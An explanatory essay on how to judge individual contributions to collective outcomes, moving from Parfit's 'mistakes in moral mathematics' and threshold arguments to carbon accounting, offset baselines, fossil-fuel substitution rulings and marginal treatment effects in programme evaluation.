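Dividing a total doesn't help when the contributions don't simply add up. The first of the "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the view that each person's act does good equal to that person's share of what the group achieves. Suppose four rescuers can save 100 trapped miners. Three have joined, and either of two people nearby could complete the team. One of the two could instead save 10 other people alone elsewhere. On the share-of-the-total view she should join the team, because a quarter of 100 lives is 25. But 110 people live if she goes elsewhere and the other person completes the team, compared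 with 100 if she joins.

In a second mission, which Philosophy Now also describes, the team needs all four people, and one of them could save 50 others alone. Her share of the joint rescue is still 25, so the share-of-the-total view implies that she should save the 50, which would leave the 100 miners to die. The last-in contribution gives the right answer in both missions, since it is 0 against 10 in the first and 100 against 50 in the second.

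Parfit's other mistakes are ignoring what sets of acts do together, ignoring small chances, ignoring small effects and ignoring imperceptible effects. Voting shows why small chances matter. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. The expected value of a vote for the better candidate is then

(average benefit per American × number of Americans) / 100 million − cost of voting.

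There are more than 200 million Americans, so the first term is more than twice the average American's benefit and could easily outweigh the burden of going to the polls.

Small effects add up in a similar way. In another of his examples, many fishermen share a lake. A fisherman who takes all he can gains some fish but lowers the total catch by much more than he gains. The loss to each of the others is trivial. If every fisherman ignores the trivial losses he causes, after a few seasons none of them can feed his children.

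### Torturers and killers

It is harder to say whether an act is excused when nobody can perceive its effects. In Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers at first turns a switch a thousand times, inflicting severe pain on one victim. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

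Parfit rejected one defence of the torturers, that a pain can't become worse unless its victim could notice. He imagined a thousand thirsty men and a thousand people who can each pour a pint into a cart of water for the men to share. Each added pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice. If relief he can't notice is no relief, then the men's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint would then relieve a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. To avoid this conclusion, one must either accept imperceptible benefits and harms or deny that "at least as bad as" carries over from step to step. Parfit accepted imperceptible benefits and harms, so on his view each torturer inflicts a great deal of suffering in total, spread thinly across the victims.

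In 1984 he nevertheless preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly because the group inflicts great suffering. Many people he knew thought a lone torturer would do nothing wrong by making an existing pain imperceptibly worse, and this explanation would convince them too.

It also covered the case of two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot would have killed. Neither man makes the victim worse off, so premise 1 excuses both. Parfit rejected the premise and argued that an act that harms nobody can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), in the journal *Utilitas*, describes an objection by the philosopher Ben Eggleston. When Parfit rejected shares of the total, he said that merely taking part in a rescue counts for nothing. Eggleston objected that it is hard to see why this should be so if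 merely taking part in a killing counts against the killer.

By then Parfit had given up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He had come to think that it was enough to consider single acts, if they are judged by what the agent had reason to expect. If each gunman shoots without knowing about the other, each has every reason to think he is killing someone, and so acts wrongly. If they planned it together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. If they didn't plan it but each expects the other to fire, holding fire can do no harm and will save the victim if the other also holds fire. The objection to shooting based on its consequences disappears only when each is certain that the other will shoot, and in that case Parfit looked to the men's motives.

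I find no gap in this reasoning except the one he left open → 

 the soldier in a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. Anyone who wants to condemn his shot for its consequences has to reject premise 1.

In the draft, Parfit also allows that each person produces a share of the total harm only where the average effect equals the marginal effect. Where they differ, he says to use the marginal effect. He also didn't think of blame as a fixed quantity to divide, so two murderers of one victim don't each deserve half a murderer's blame.

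### The butcher's order

Most real cases involve uncertainty about thresholds. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect is

(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken.

That is also the average effect of all the purchases. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because with crates of 100 instead of 25, a purchase is a quarter as likely to trigger an order, but the order is four times as large. If a chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it, the purchase does more harm than good in expectation, and the shopper has no right to assume premise 2.

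In Kagan's example, a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy, all of them make a difference, not just the 25th customer, because the order would not have gone out had any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy, none of them makes a difference, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates for 66. Kagan accepts that a shopper who somehow knew that 66 others would buy could therefore buy a chicken without causing any suffering.

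He extends the argument to the torturers by denying that their effects are all imperceptible. If the victim is asked "are you in pain?" at each setting of the machine, he answers no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on, so his answer must change somewhere in between. The change may be as slight as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. At least one switch therefore affects how he feels, and a torturer who doesn't know which one risks turning it.

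An identity explains why the expected effect so often equals the average. Let h(k) be the harm when k people act. Then

h(n) − h(0) = [h(1) − h(0)] + [h(2) − h(1)] + … + [h(n) − h(n − 1)].

The average effect of n steps is their total effect divided by n, which equals the mean of their marginal effects. Someone who is equally likely to face any of the steps should expect this average, but someone who knows which step they face should expect the effect of that step, which could be zero or enormous.

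### Buffers and waste

Consumers often know something about how close sales are to the threshold that would change production. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. His neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale matters only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell. For that sale to add one shirt to expected production, the chance of triggering the 5,000-shirt increase would have to be 1 in 5,000, and it is far lower. If monthly sales followed a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, for instance, the chance would be about 1 in 80 billion.

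Budolfson concludes that reasoning without empirical evidence cannot show that the expected effect of an act equals the average effect. He is right, and elections show how much the expected effect depends on what people know. Suppose a million other people vote. If each is equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 1,250. If each is known to have a 51% chance of choosing the favourite, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. But if that percentage could equally well be anything from 48 to 54, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. If one candidate's victory would be worth 1 unit to each of 2 million residents, a vote for that candidate would then have an expected value of about 33 units.

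His further claim, that waste in real supply chains pushes the expected effect of buying meat close to zero, is less convincing. Richard's surplus absorbs small changes in sales because he prints 20,000 shirts whatever he sells. A butcher who always orders a tenth more than he sells also wastes meat, but his orders follow his sales, so one more purchase leads him to order 1.1 more chickens in expectation. Waste breaks the equality only if it absorbs changes in demand and shoppers can tell that they are far from the next threshold.

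The same goes for Budolfson's electricity example. He says one household's saving disappears among the insignificant digits when the company adds up its meters, but rounding is another threshold. If the company rounds to the nearest 1,000 units and nobody knows the other digits, saving one unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering the rounded total by 1,000.

He has better evidence on beef. Ranchers who lease government land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow, so a slightly lower price wouldn't reduce their herds. For the same reason, a fairly large group of abstainers wouldn't reduce them either. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in a blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), that the best reasons for thinking one person's restraint is useless are often equally good reasons for thinking the group's is. Whether they are equally good depends on the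 size of the group. For example, 2,000 more customers wouldn't change how many shirts the shirt seller Richard prints, but 4,000 more would make him print another 5,000.

### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who has criticised the appeal to expected effects, thinks we should reject premise 1. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory but doesn't imagine that it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is at least partly right, because an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

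In her account, an act can help bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Someone who pours a pint into a half-empty cart can help the thirsty men, because they might still go thirsty if too few pints are added, but someone who arrives when the cart is full can't, because her pint would only make another pint overflow. This distinguishes useful contributions from superfluous ones without requiring any single pint to make a noticeable difference.

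In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that helping in Nefsky's sense gives anyone a reason to act. If the men will be no better off for her pint, it is unclear why she should care about having helped. Suppose she could instead give her pint to a man lying beside the road, who would certainly benefit. If her pint in the cart would really benefit nobody, she should give it to him. To compare the two uses, she needs to know how much good each is likely to do, and Nefsky's notion of helping doesn't measure that. Nefsky's account may describe how voters and volunteers see themselves, but they can't use it to decide where to put their effort.

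### Doing one's part

Marginal reasoning can leave Alice and Bob stuck with their joint project, which produces 15, when separate projects would produce 20. If only one of them switched, they would produce 10. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, thought a moral theory should do better. He called a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best outcome they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

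Regan proved that no theory that looks only at people's acts is adaptable. Suppose such a theory always leaves each person some act that satisfies it, and suppose Alice and Bob both pay into the joint project. If both satisfy the theory, it isn't adaptable, because together they could have produced 20. If at least one of them doesn't, say Alice, then the theory requires her to fund a small project when Bob pays into the joint one. If she does that, the total is 10. If Bob isn't satisfying the theory, Alice could have raised the total to 15 by joining him. If he is, the two of them could have produced 20. Either way, the theory isn't adaptable.

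Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also covers how people reach their decisions. Under it, each person should find out who else is willing to co-operate, then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. If Bob is willing, he and Alice fund separate projects, but if his mind is made up, she joins him. Alice can use the excuse that Bob was going to pay in anyway only if she has checked that he was.

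In a 1988 draft, Parfit calls the project misguided. He thought it enough to add that Alice and Bob together act wrongly if they could together have done better, while each still acts on the best available prediction of what the other will do. Such predictions can be easy even without communication. Suppose two rescuers save 9 people if both choose plan A, 10 if both choose B, 10 if both choose C and nobody if they choose differently. Both should choose A, because it is the only one of the three plans that stands out. Parfit also notes that Regan admits his theory can't fully explain how people manage to co-operate.

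### When people reason alike

Sometimes people can't talk to each other but think alike, so one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Suppose two factories share a river. If either dumps its waste, the village downstream suffers a harm of 10, and a second load adds no further harm. Dumping saves each factory 1. The total is 0 if neither dumps, −9 if one does and −8 if both do. An owner who is sure that the other factory will dump can correctly say that her own dumping improves the total by 1.

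Causal decision theorists tell her to consider only what her choice would cause. If she can't influence the other owner, she should treat the probability p that he dumps as fixed. The expected value is then −9 + p if she dumps and −9p if she refrains, so she should dump if p is above 0.9.

Evidential decision theorists tell her to weight each outcome by its probability given her choice. If the owners are so alike that each has a 95% chance of choosing as the other does, the expected value of dumping is −8.05 and that of refraining is −0.45, so she should refrain. The excuse that "he would have dumped anyway" fails because if she refrains, he probably does too.

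A causal theorist will object that this confuses good news with good effects. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, giving up cigarettes would be a good sign but would prevent nothing. Likewise, if the other owner has already decided to dump, her own restraint costs 1 and doesn't spare the village. Evidential theorists can answer that two owners who reason evidentially will usually spare the village, while two pessimistic causal theorists will not. Causal theorists accept this as a reason to make an agreement beforehand, or to become someone whose restraint others can predict, but not as a reason to refrain once it is too late for either.

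The disagreement between evidential and causal theorists could matter even when one person's choice is only weak evidence about what others will do, because that evidence can apply to many people. Suppose one shopper's decision to give up chicken is evidence that raises the probability of each of 50 million others doing so by 1 in 100,000. An evidential theorist adds 500 abstainers to the expected outcome, and a causal theorist adds none. But the shopper may already know what moved her, such as a documentary that millions of people saw. Given that knowledge, her decision may add almost no evidence about theirs, and the two theorists would then give her nearly the same advice.

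## What does emissions accounting teach?

A company that buys electricity is in a similar position to Kagan's shopper. It shares a grid with millions of other customers, and nobody can trace its electricity to a particular power plant. Attributional accounting divides existing emissions among the companies that produce, buy or use things, so its figures are usually average shares. Consequential accounting estimates how much a decision changes total emissions, which gives a marginal contribution, or a collective effect if a whole group makes the decision.

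### One data centre, two grids

Let E be a grid's yearly emissions when its customers use Q megawatt-hours (MWh). The average factor is E/Q. A marginal factor is the change in E divided by the change in Q that causes it. The short-run marginal factor assumes a fixed set of power plants, so it depends on which plant generates more when demand rises. The long-run marginal factor also counts the plants that companies build or keep open because demand has risen.

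Suppose a company wants to build a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 876,000 MWh a year, on one of two imaginary grids. River gets 80% of its electricity from dams and 20% from coal plants that emit 1,000 kg of CO₂ per MWh. The dams already use all their water, so the coal plants would have to meet any new demand. After some years, River's utility would build new plants to supply the data centre, with three quarters of the electricity coming from wind and the rest from gas at 400 kg per MWh. Plains gets half its electricity from coal, a quarter from gas and a quarter from wind. A gas plant there has spare capacity to meet new demand, and any new plant would also burn gas.

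| Factor | River, kg per MWh | Plains, kg per MWh | River, tonnes a year | Plains, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 200 | 600 | 175,200 | 525,600 |
| Short-run marginal | 1,000 | 400 | 876,000 | 350,400 |
| Long-run marginal | 100 | 400 | 87,600 | 350,400 |

River looks better on the average and long-run factors, and Plains looks better on the short-run factor. Until River's new plants open, each MWh used there emits 600 kg more than at Plains, and afterwards it emits 300 kg less. If the data centre runs for 20 years, River is therefore the better site as long as the plants open within about six years and eight months.

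Using the average factor leads to the right site here only by luck. If River's utility planned to build gas plants and Plains's utility planned to build wind farms, Plains would be the better site in every year, but today's averages would be the same.

Average factors also spread the increase over everyone on the grid. Suppose River's customers used 10 million MWh before the data centre opened, which caused 2 million tonnes of emissions. In the data centre's first year, the coal plants emit another 876,000 tonnes, and the average factor rises from 200 to 264 kg per MWh. The data centre's share is about 232,000 tonnes. The other 644,000 tonnes of the increase are attributed to the existing customers, even though their electricity use did not change.

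Some hydropower grids behave differently from River. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, simulated a year of hourly operation on a 1,493-node model of the grid in western North America. Short-run marginal factors were low and stable in the Pacific Northwest, where hydropower dominates, and often high in the coal-heavy Intermountain West. When used to choose sites, shift computing or buy renewable power, these factors predicted the simulated change in emissions with over 85% accuracy. But a simulation of one year's operation leaves out the power plants that companies would build in response to a data centre. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid with a long-run marginal emission rate*, found that long-run factors predict the effect of lasting changes in demand better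 than average or short-run ones.

Researchers who want a total often use average emission factors. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) does so, but recommends consequential methods for deciding where or when to run a new data centre. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) applies both marginal and average factors to 2,132 data centres. Marginal factors give 101 million tonnes of CO₂, and average factors give roughly 105 million. Totals this close can still hide large differences between sites. Closing all 2,132 centres would not save 101 million tonnes either, because such a large drop in demand would change which power plants are marginal.

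### The same tonne in several books

Most companies that report emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards overseen by two nonprofits. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) summarises its three categories of emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain, from suppliers to customers.

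Suppose a coal plant emits a tonne of CO₂ while generating electricity for a chip factory. That tonne is Scope 1 for the plant's owner and Scope 2 for the chip maker. It is Scope 3 for both the cloud company that buys the chips and a firm that rents the cloud company's computers. The Protocol's 2011 Scope 3 standard accepts this overlap because each company might be able to help reduce the emissions, but it warns against adding up companies' Scope 3 figures to get a regional total. As with cancers that count towards both smoking and drinking, the tonne is double counted only when someone adds the separate figures together.

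Much of the technology industry's footprint is shared in this way. NewClimate Institute (2026) attributes about half of the big technology companies' emissions to data-centre electricity and the rest to their suppliers' factories, mainly those that make semiconductors.

A company's Scope 3 emissions can fall without total emissions falling. If the cloud company switches to a chip maker that runs on hydropower, its Scope 3 emissions go down. But if a rival then buys the chips from the coal-powered factory, the same emissions now count toward the rival's Scope 3.

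### The dispute over Scope 2

Worland (2026) reports in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* that carbon accounting can turn an open conversation with an executive into "guarded talking points". The most heated argument is about electricity. Since 2015, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has required most companies to report their emissions from purchased energy (Scope 2) using two methods. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the grid's average emissions factor. The market-based method uses the company's contracts, so a company that buys a renewable energy certificate for every MWh it uses can report zero emissions from that electricity, even if it uses the electricity at night and all its certificates come from solar farms.

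In July 2025 the Protocol's Independent Standards Board approved a stricter proposal for public consultation. It would require large companies to match their electricity consumption hour by hour with certificates from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. The board did not approve a proposal for routine reporting of marginal emissions and sent it to a separate working group, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026).

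The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). In *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, Nellissery and Todea (2026) report that 70% of respondents gave hourly matching little or no support. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured it. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, and many of them would have to follow the rule or pay for it, so these figures don't measure informed opinion in general. Their worry about cost is real, though. Nellissery and Todea, whose group represents buyers of renewable power, estimate that hourly matching would raise the cost of power contracts by 98 to 139%. They also find that annual matching already covers 40% of hours.

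Some opponents would keep annual matching. Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies, including Apple and Amazon, asked the Protocol in April 2026 to make parts of the revision optional. Others want companies to measure avoided emissions. WattTime, a nonprofit that supplies data on marginal emissions, proposed using marginal factors to calculate both the emissions a company's consumption causes and those its renewable power prevents. Large technology companies are divided. NewClimate Institute (2024) lists Google as a supporter of hourly matching and Amazon and Meta as champions of a rival partnership, Emissions First.

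A small example shows what each approach can miss. A company uses 1 MWh at night on a grid where a gas plant meets any extra demand and emits 400 kg. If the company buys a certificate for that hour from an old local dam, it reports zero emissions under hourly matching. But total emissions are 400 kg higher, because the dam would have run anyway. If the company instead pays for 1 MWh from a new solar farm on a distant coal grid, which prevents 900 kg, total emissions fall by 500 kg. Yet it can't count the solar farm under hourly matching because the farm is too far away. Avoided-emissions accounting gives the right answer here, but only if the farm would not have been built without the company's money. Otherwise, the purchase prevents nothing and total emissions rise by 400 kg.

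Both approaches therefore depend on additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the intervention. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7...* (Riepin and Brown, 2024) finds in its models that hourly matching reduces emissions across the electricity system, even as grids become cleaner. WattTime's *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol’s Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026) objects that the studies behind the proposal assume buyers pay for new plants, though the proposal didn't require them to. It cites a study of hydrogen production in which hourly matching "lost all of its consequential impact" without additionality.

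WattTime has a stake in marginal accounting, but its objection is sound. A defender of the proposal could reply that if enough companies need clean power at night, certificates for those hours will become expensive enough to pay for new plants. That claim is about the companies' collective effect, and it will be false as long as old dams and nuclear plants can meet the demand. Avoided-emissions accounting has critics too. The environmental group NRDC, in *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting*, describes it as offsetting and warns that companies could use it to claim success without delivering it.

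The board has moved towards giving each camp its own metric. According to the July minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a supermajority supported developing two market-based metrics. One would require clean power that is new, local and matched in time. The other would allow annual matching with wide geographic boundaries or none, to keep the market large. Two weeks later the Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol (2026) plans a consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028.

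The 2015 rules therefore still apply in December 2026. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. Wright (2026) reported in November, in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, that the initiative's new rules will still require major electricity users to disclose how well their use matches renewable generation hour by hour.

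### Offsets and inflated baselines

Companies have bought and sold avoided emissions as carbon offsets for decades. A project earns credits equal to its baseline minus its observed emissions, where the baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. A higher baseline gives the seller more credits to sell, and the buyer, who only wants the credits, has little reason to object.

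*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) compared each of 26 forest-protection projects in six countries with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas that had faced similar deforestation pressure. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the projects had been expected to generate up to 89 million carbon credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million of those, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions in emissions.

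*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (Guizar-Coutiño et al., 2022) seems to reach a much more favorable conclusion. It matched patches of forest inside 40 projects with similar patches outside, and found 47% less deforestation inside during the first five years. But a project can reduce deforestation that much and still sell mostly worthless credits. Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares would be lost without the project, the true figure is 200, and 106 are lost with the project. Deforestation is 47% lower than it would have been, but the developer claims to have saved 894 hectares and has saved 94, so about nine in ten credits are worthless.

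California's forest offset programme set baselines partly from regional averages of how much carbon forests hold. These averages mixed very different forests, so an owner whose trees naturally held more carbon than the average could earn credits without changing anything. Owners knew which forests they had, so those whose forests were furthest above the average had the most reason to join. In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley and colleagues (2022) recalculated the averages using forests with similar tree species and estimated that 29% of the credits they analysed, representing 30 million tonnes of CO₂, were excess.

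Wind farms have a similar problem, since many are profitable without credits. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel and colleagues, 2025) studied Indian wind farms that received credits from a United Nations scheme. At least 52% of the credits went to farms that seemed at least as good an investment as others built without credits, so developers would very likely have built them anyway. Each of those credits let its buyer emit a tonne without a matching reduction elsewhere.

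In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst and colleagues (2024) combined studies covering almost 1 billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They estimated that less than 16% represented real reductions. The figure was 11% for cookstoves and 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas from chemical factories. It is much easier to predict how much HFC-23 a factory would have vented without the project than what would have happened to a forest or how a family would have cooked.

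### Shares of warming

During the negotiations for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that industrialised countries cut their emissions in proportion to the warming that each had caused. Negotiators didn't adopt this Brazilian Proposal, but researchers spent years working out how to calculate the shares. If warming were simply proportional to emissions, each country's share would be the same whichever others one removed first. It isn't, partly because each extra unit of CO₂ in the atmosphere traps less heat than the one before. A standard approximation for the extra heat, in watts per square metre, is

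F = 5.35 · ln(C / C₀),

where C is the concentration of CO₂ and C₀ is the concentration before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million (ppm).

*Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* (Trudinger and Enting, 2005) compares ways of dividing responsibility when effects are nonlinear. To see why the choice matters, suppose one country, Early, raises the carbon dioxide concentration from 280 to 350 ppm, and another, Late, then raises it from 350 to 420. Together they add 2.17 watts per square metre of forcing.

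| Method | Early | Late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one country and keep the other | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| Multiply each country's 70 ppm by today's marginal effect | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Add emissions in the order they occurred | 1.19 | 0.98 | 2.17 |
| Shapley value | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.17 |

Scaling up the figures in the top two rows to match the total gives each country half. Adding emissions in the order they occurred gives Early 55%. Early can object that its CO₂ traps no more heat today than Late's does. Late can reply that Early had already used up the most sensitive part of the range, so Late's share shouldn't be larger. Physics can't settle this, because the two countries already agree on the CO₂ concentrations and how much heat they trap.

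Lawsuits against fossil fuel companies have revived the question. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, use a leave-one-out method, in which they simulate the climate with all historical emissions and then without the emissions from one company's operations and products. From the difference in global temperature, they estimate the change in extreme heat in each region and the income lost as a result. They estimate that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. For all 111 producers in their data, the figure is $28 trillion.

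Chevron's figure is a last-in contribution. Because warming and its economic damage are both nonlinear, such figures for separate companies need not sum to the damage the companies caused together. They also overlap with the contributions of the drivers and airlines that burned the fuel. A more important limit in practice is that the method removes Chevron's emissions but holds everyone else's at their historical level, so no rival pumps more oil to serve Chevron's customers. That comparison may suit a court that wants to know what Chevron's emissions did, but it doesn't show how much cooler the world would be if Chevron had never drilled.

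### Would someone else supply the coal?

Fossil fuel producers often argue that leaving their coal or oil in the ground would make no difference because others would supply it. Economists can test this with two elasticities. The supply elasticity s is the percentage by which other producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity d is the percentage by which buyers cut consumption in response to the same price rise.

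Suppose a small producer withdraws W units from a market of Q units, and the price rises by a fraction x. Other producers supply about s·x·Q more, and buyers use d·x·Q less. Together these changes must fill the gap:

s·x·Q + d·x·Q = W, so x = W / [(s + d)·Q].

Other producers therefore replace s/(s + d) of each withdrawn unit, and consumption falls by d/(s + d). If s is 0.6 and d is 0.4, withdrawing 1 million barrels a day from a market of 100 million raises the price by about 1%. Other producers add 600,000 barrels a day, replacing 60% of the withdrawn oil, and buyers use 400,000 fewer. Other producers replace the full amount only if buyers don't respond to price or if those producers can expand without limit at the same cost.

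The calculation also works in the other direction. Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions*, estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the proposed pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. They put the resulting emissions at up to 110 million tonnes a year, four times the US State Department's highest estimate.

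Emissions depend on the type of fuel burned as well as the quantity. If buyers who use less coal switch to gas, emissions from the gas offset part of the reduction. If the replacement coal is dirtier than the coal it replaces, that offsets more of it. The elasticities also depend on the time horizon, since rivals need years to open mines and buyers need years to replace furnaces and cars.

Courts have mostly rejected the claim that other suppliers would fully replace the fuel from a blocked project. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a US appeals court reviewed four leases covering about 2 billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had assumed that refusing the leases would not affect national emissions, because power plants would get the same amount of coal elsewhere. The court called this assumption irrational because reducing the supply of coal would raise its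 price and make other fuels more attractive. It sent the decision back to the agency but left the leases in force.

An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), when he refused permission for a coal mine in New South Wales. The developer argued that steelmakers would buy the same coal from other mines. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no evidence that they would. He also held that a mine's harm doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical other mine might do the same harm. His finding about evidence disputes the claim that the mine makes no difference. His other reason would apply even if the claim were true, and so rejects premise 1 of the excuse that Glover examined. (The mine's effects on the town and the landscape also counted against it.)

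In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that Surrey's county council should have assessed the emissions from burning the oil produced by wells in the county, not just the emissions from the site. Lord Leggatt also rejected the argument that other oil would fully replace any left undeveloped, citing estimates that each undeveloped barrel reduces long-run consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. The 40% in the example above is the middle of that range. Three months later, the High Court applied *Finch* and quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven. The developer had claimed that its coal would replace American coal, and the judge held that the government's assumption of no net increase in emissions was legally flawed.

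Other rulings have been more favourable to producers. In May 2024 an Australian federal appeals court upheld the environment minister's approach to two coal mine expansions, in which she had accepted that buyers could get coal elsewhere. The court decided only whether her approach was lawful, not whether she was right about the market. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a new railway for crude oil did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects. It also told judges to defer to agencies on such questions. The decision makes a ruling like *WildEarth Guardians* harder to obtain, although the case wasn't about substitution.

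The formula also implies that counting all the emissions from burning a mine's coal as the effect of opening the mine overstates that effect. At elasticities of 0.6 and 0.4, a mine whose coal emits 10 million tonnes raises total emissions by about 4 million tonnes, if the coal it displaces is equally dirty.

### Separate books

The mine's owner should still record the full 10 million tonnes in its Scope 3 inventory, because those emissions come from burning its coal. If every mine's owner reported only the smaller figure, as 4 million would be here, most of the coal industry's emissions would be missing from the industry's inventories. A government deciding whether to allow the mine needs the 4 million figure, because using 10 million would overestimate how much a refusal could reduce emissions.

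The Greenhouse Gas Protocol now plans to separate such figures. In July 2026 it proposed one statement for physical emissions, another for emissions under contracts and certificates, and a third for the effects of a company's actions. GHG Management Institute's *Market-based approaches in multi-statement GHG reporting* (2025) had argued that separate statements are needed because no single metric is enough. The Protocol tells companies that want to start early to report the three kinds of figure "without netting between categories".

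That instruction matters even when every estimate is correct. Suppose two companies each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and together they finance a wind farm that prevents 100,000. Neither could have financed it alone, so each can truthfully report that those 100,000 tonnes would have been emitted without its money. If each subtracts them from its inventory, both report zero, even though together they emitted 200,000 tonnes and the wind farm prevented only 100,000.

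## What does impact evaluation teach?

Each of the two companies says the wind farm would not exist without its money. Nobody can check this by inspecting the wind farm, because the claim is about what would have happened if the company had kept its money. Evaluators of public programmes have the same problem with every person who finds a job or gets a vaccine. They look for other people whose experience shows what would have happened without the programme.

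Let Yᵢ(1) be person i's outcome with the programme and Yᵢ(0) their outcome without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The programme's effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes at the same time.

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the programme. Apart from chance differences, the people who lose the lottery show what would have happened to the winners without it, so the gap between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the programme's mean effect. This works because the mean of the individual effects equals the difference between the mean outcomes with and without the programme. But the gap doesn't show how the effect varies between people. Suppose 60 of 100 jobseekers with a coach find work, and 50 of 100 without one. The results would be the same whether the coach helped 10 people and harmed nobody, or helped 30 and harmed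 20.

### The average and the next person

The average also applies only to the kind of people who joined the trial. Suppose a training course costs £3,500 per person and has 300 places for 1,000 eligible people, and those who would gain most sign up first. Each person has a rank u, from 0 for the keenest to 1 for the most reluctant, and would gain £6,000 − £10,000u.

| People on the course | Average gain | Net of the £3,500 cost |
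|---|---|---|
| The 300 now enrolled | £4,500 | +£1,000 |
| The next person admitted | £3,000 | −£500 |
| The next 100 people admitted | £2,500 | −£1,000 |
| All 1,000 | £1,000 | −£2,500 |

A trial among the 300 would find a gain of £4,500. That is the right figure for deciding whether to close the course, which would lose a net £300,000, but not for deciding whether to add 100 places, which would lose about £100,000.

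The economists Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, built their account of policy evaluation on the gain to people who are on the borderline between taking part and staying out. They call it the marginal treatment effect. Leaving aside other characteristics, it is

MTE(u) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u ],

the expected gain among people whose reluctance is exactly u. In the example it is £6,000 − £10,000u, and every figure in the middle column is an average of it over some range of u.

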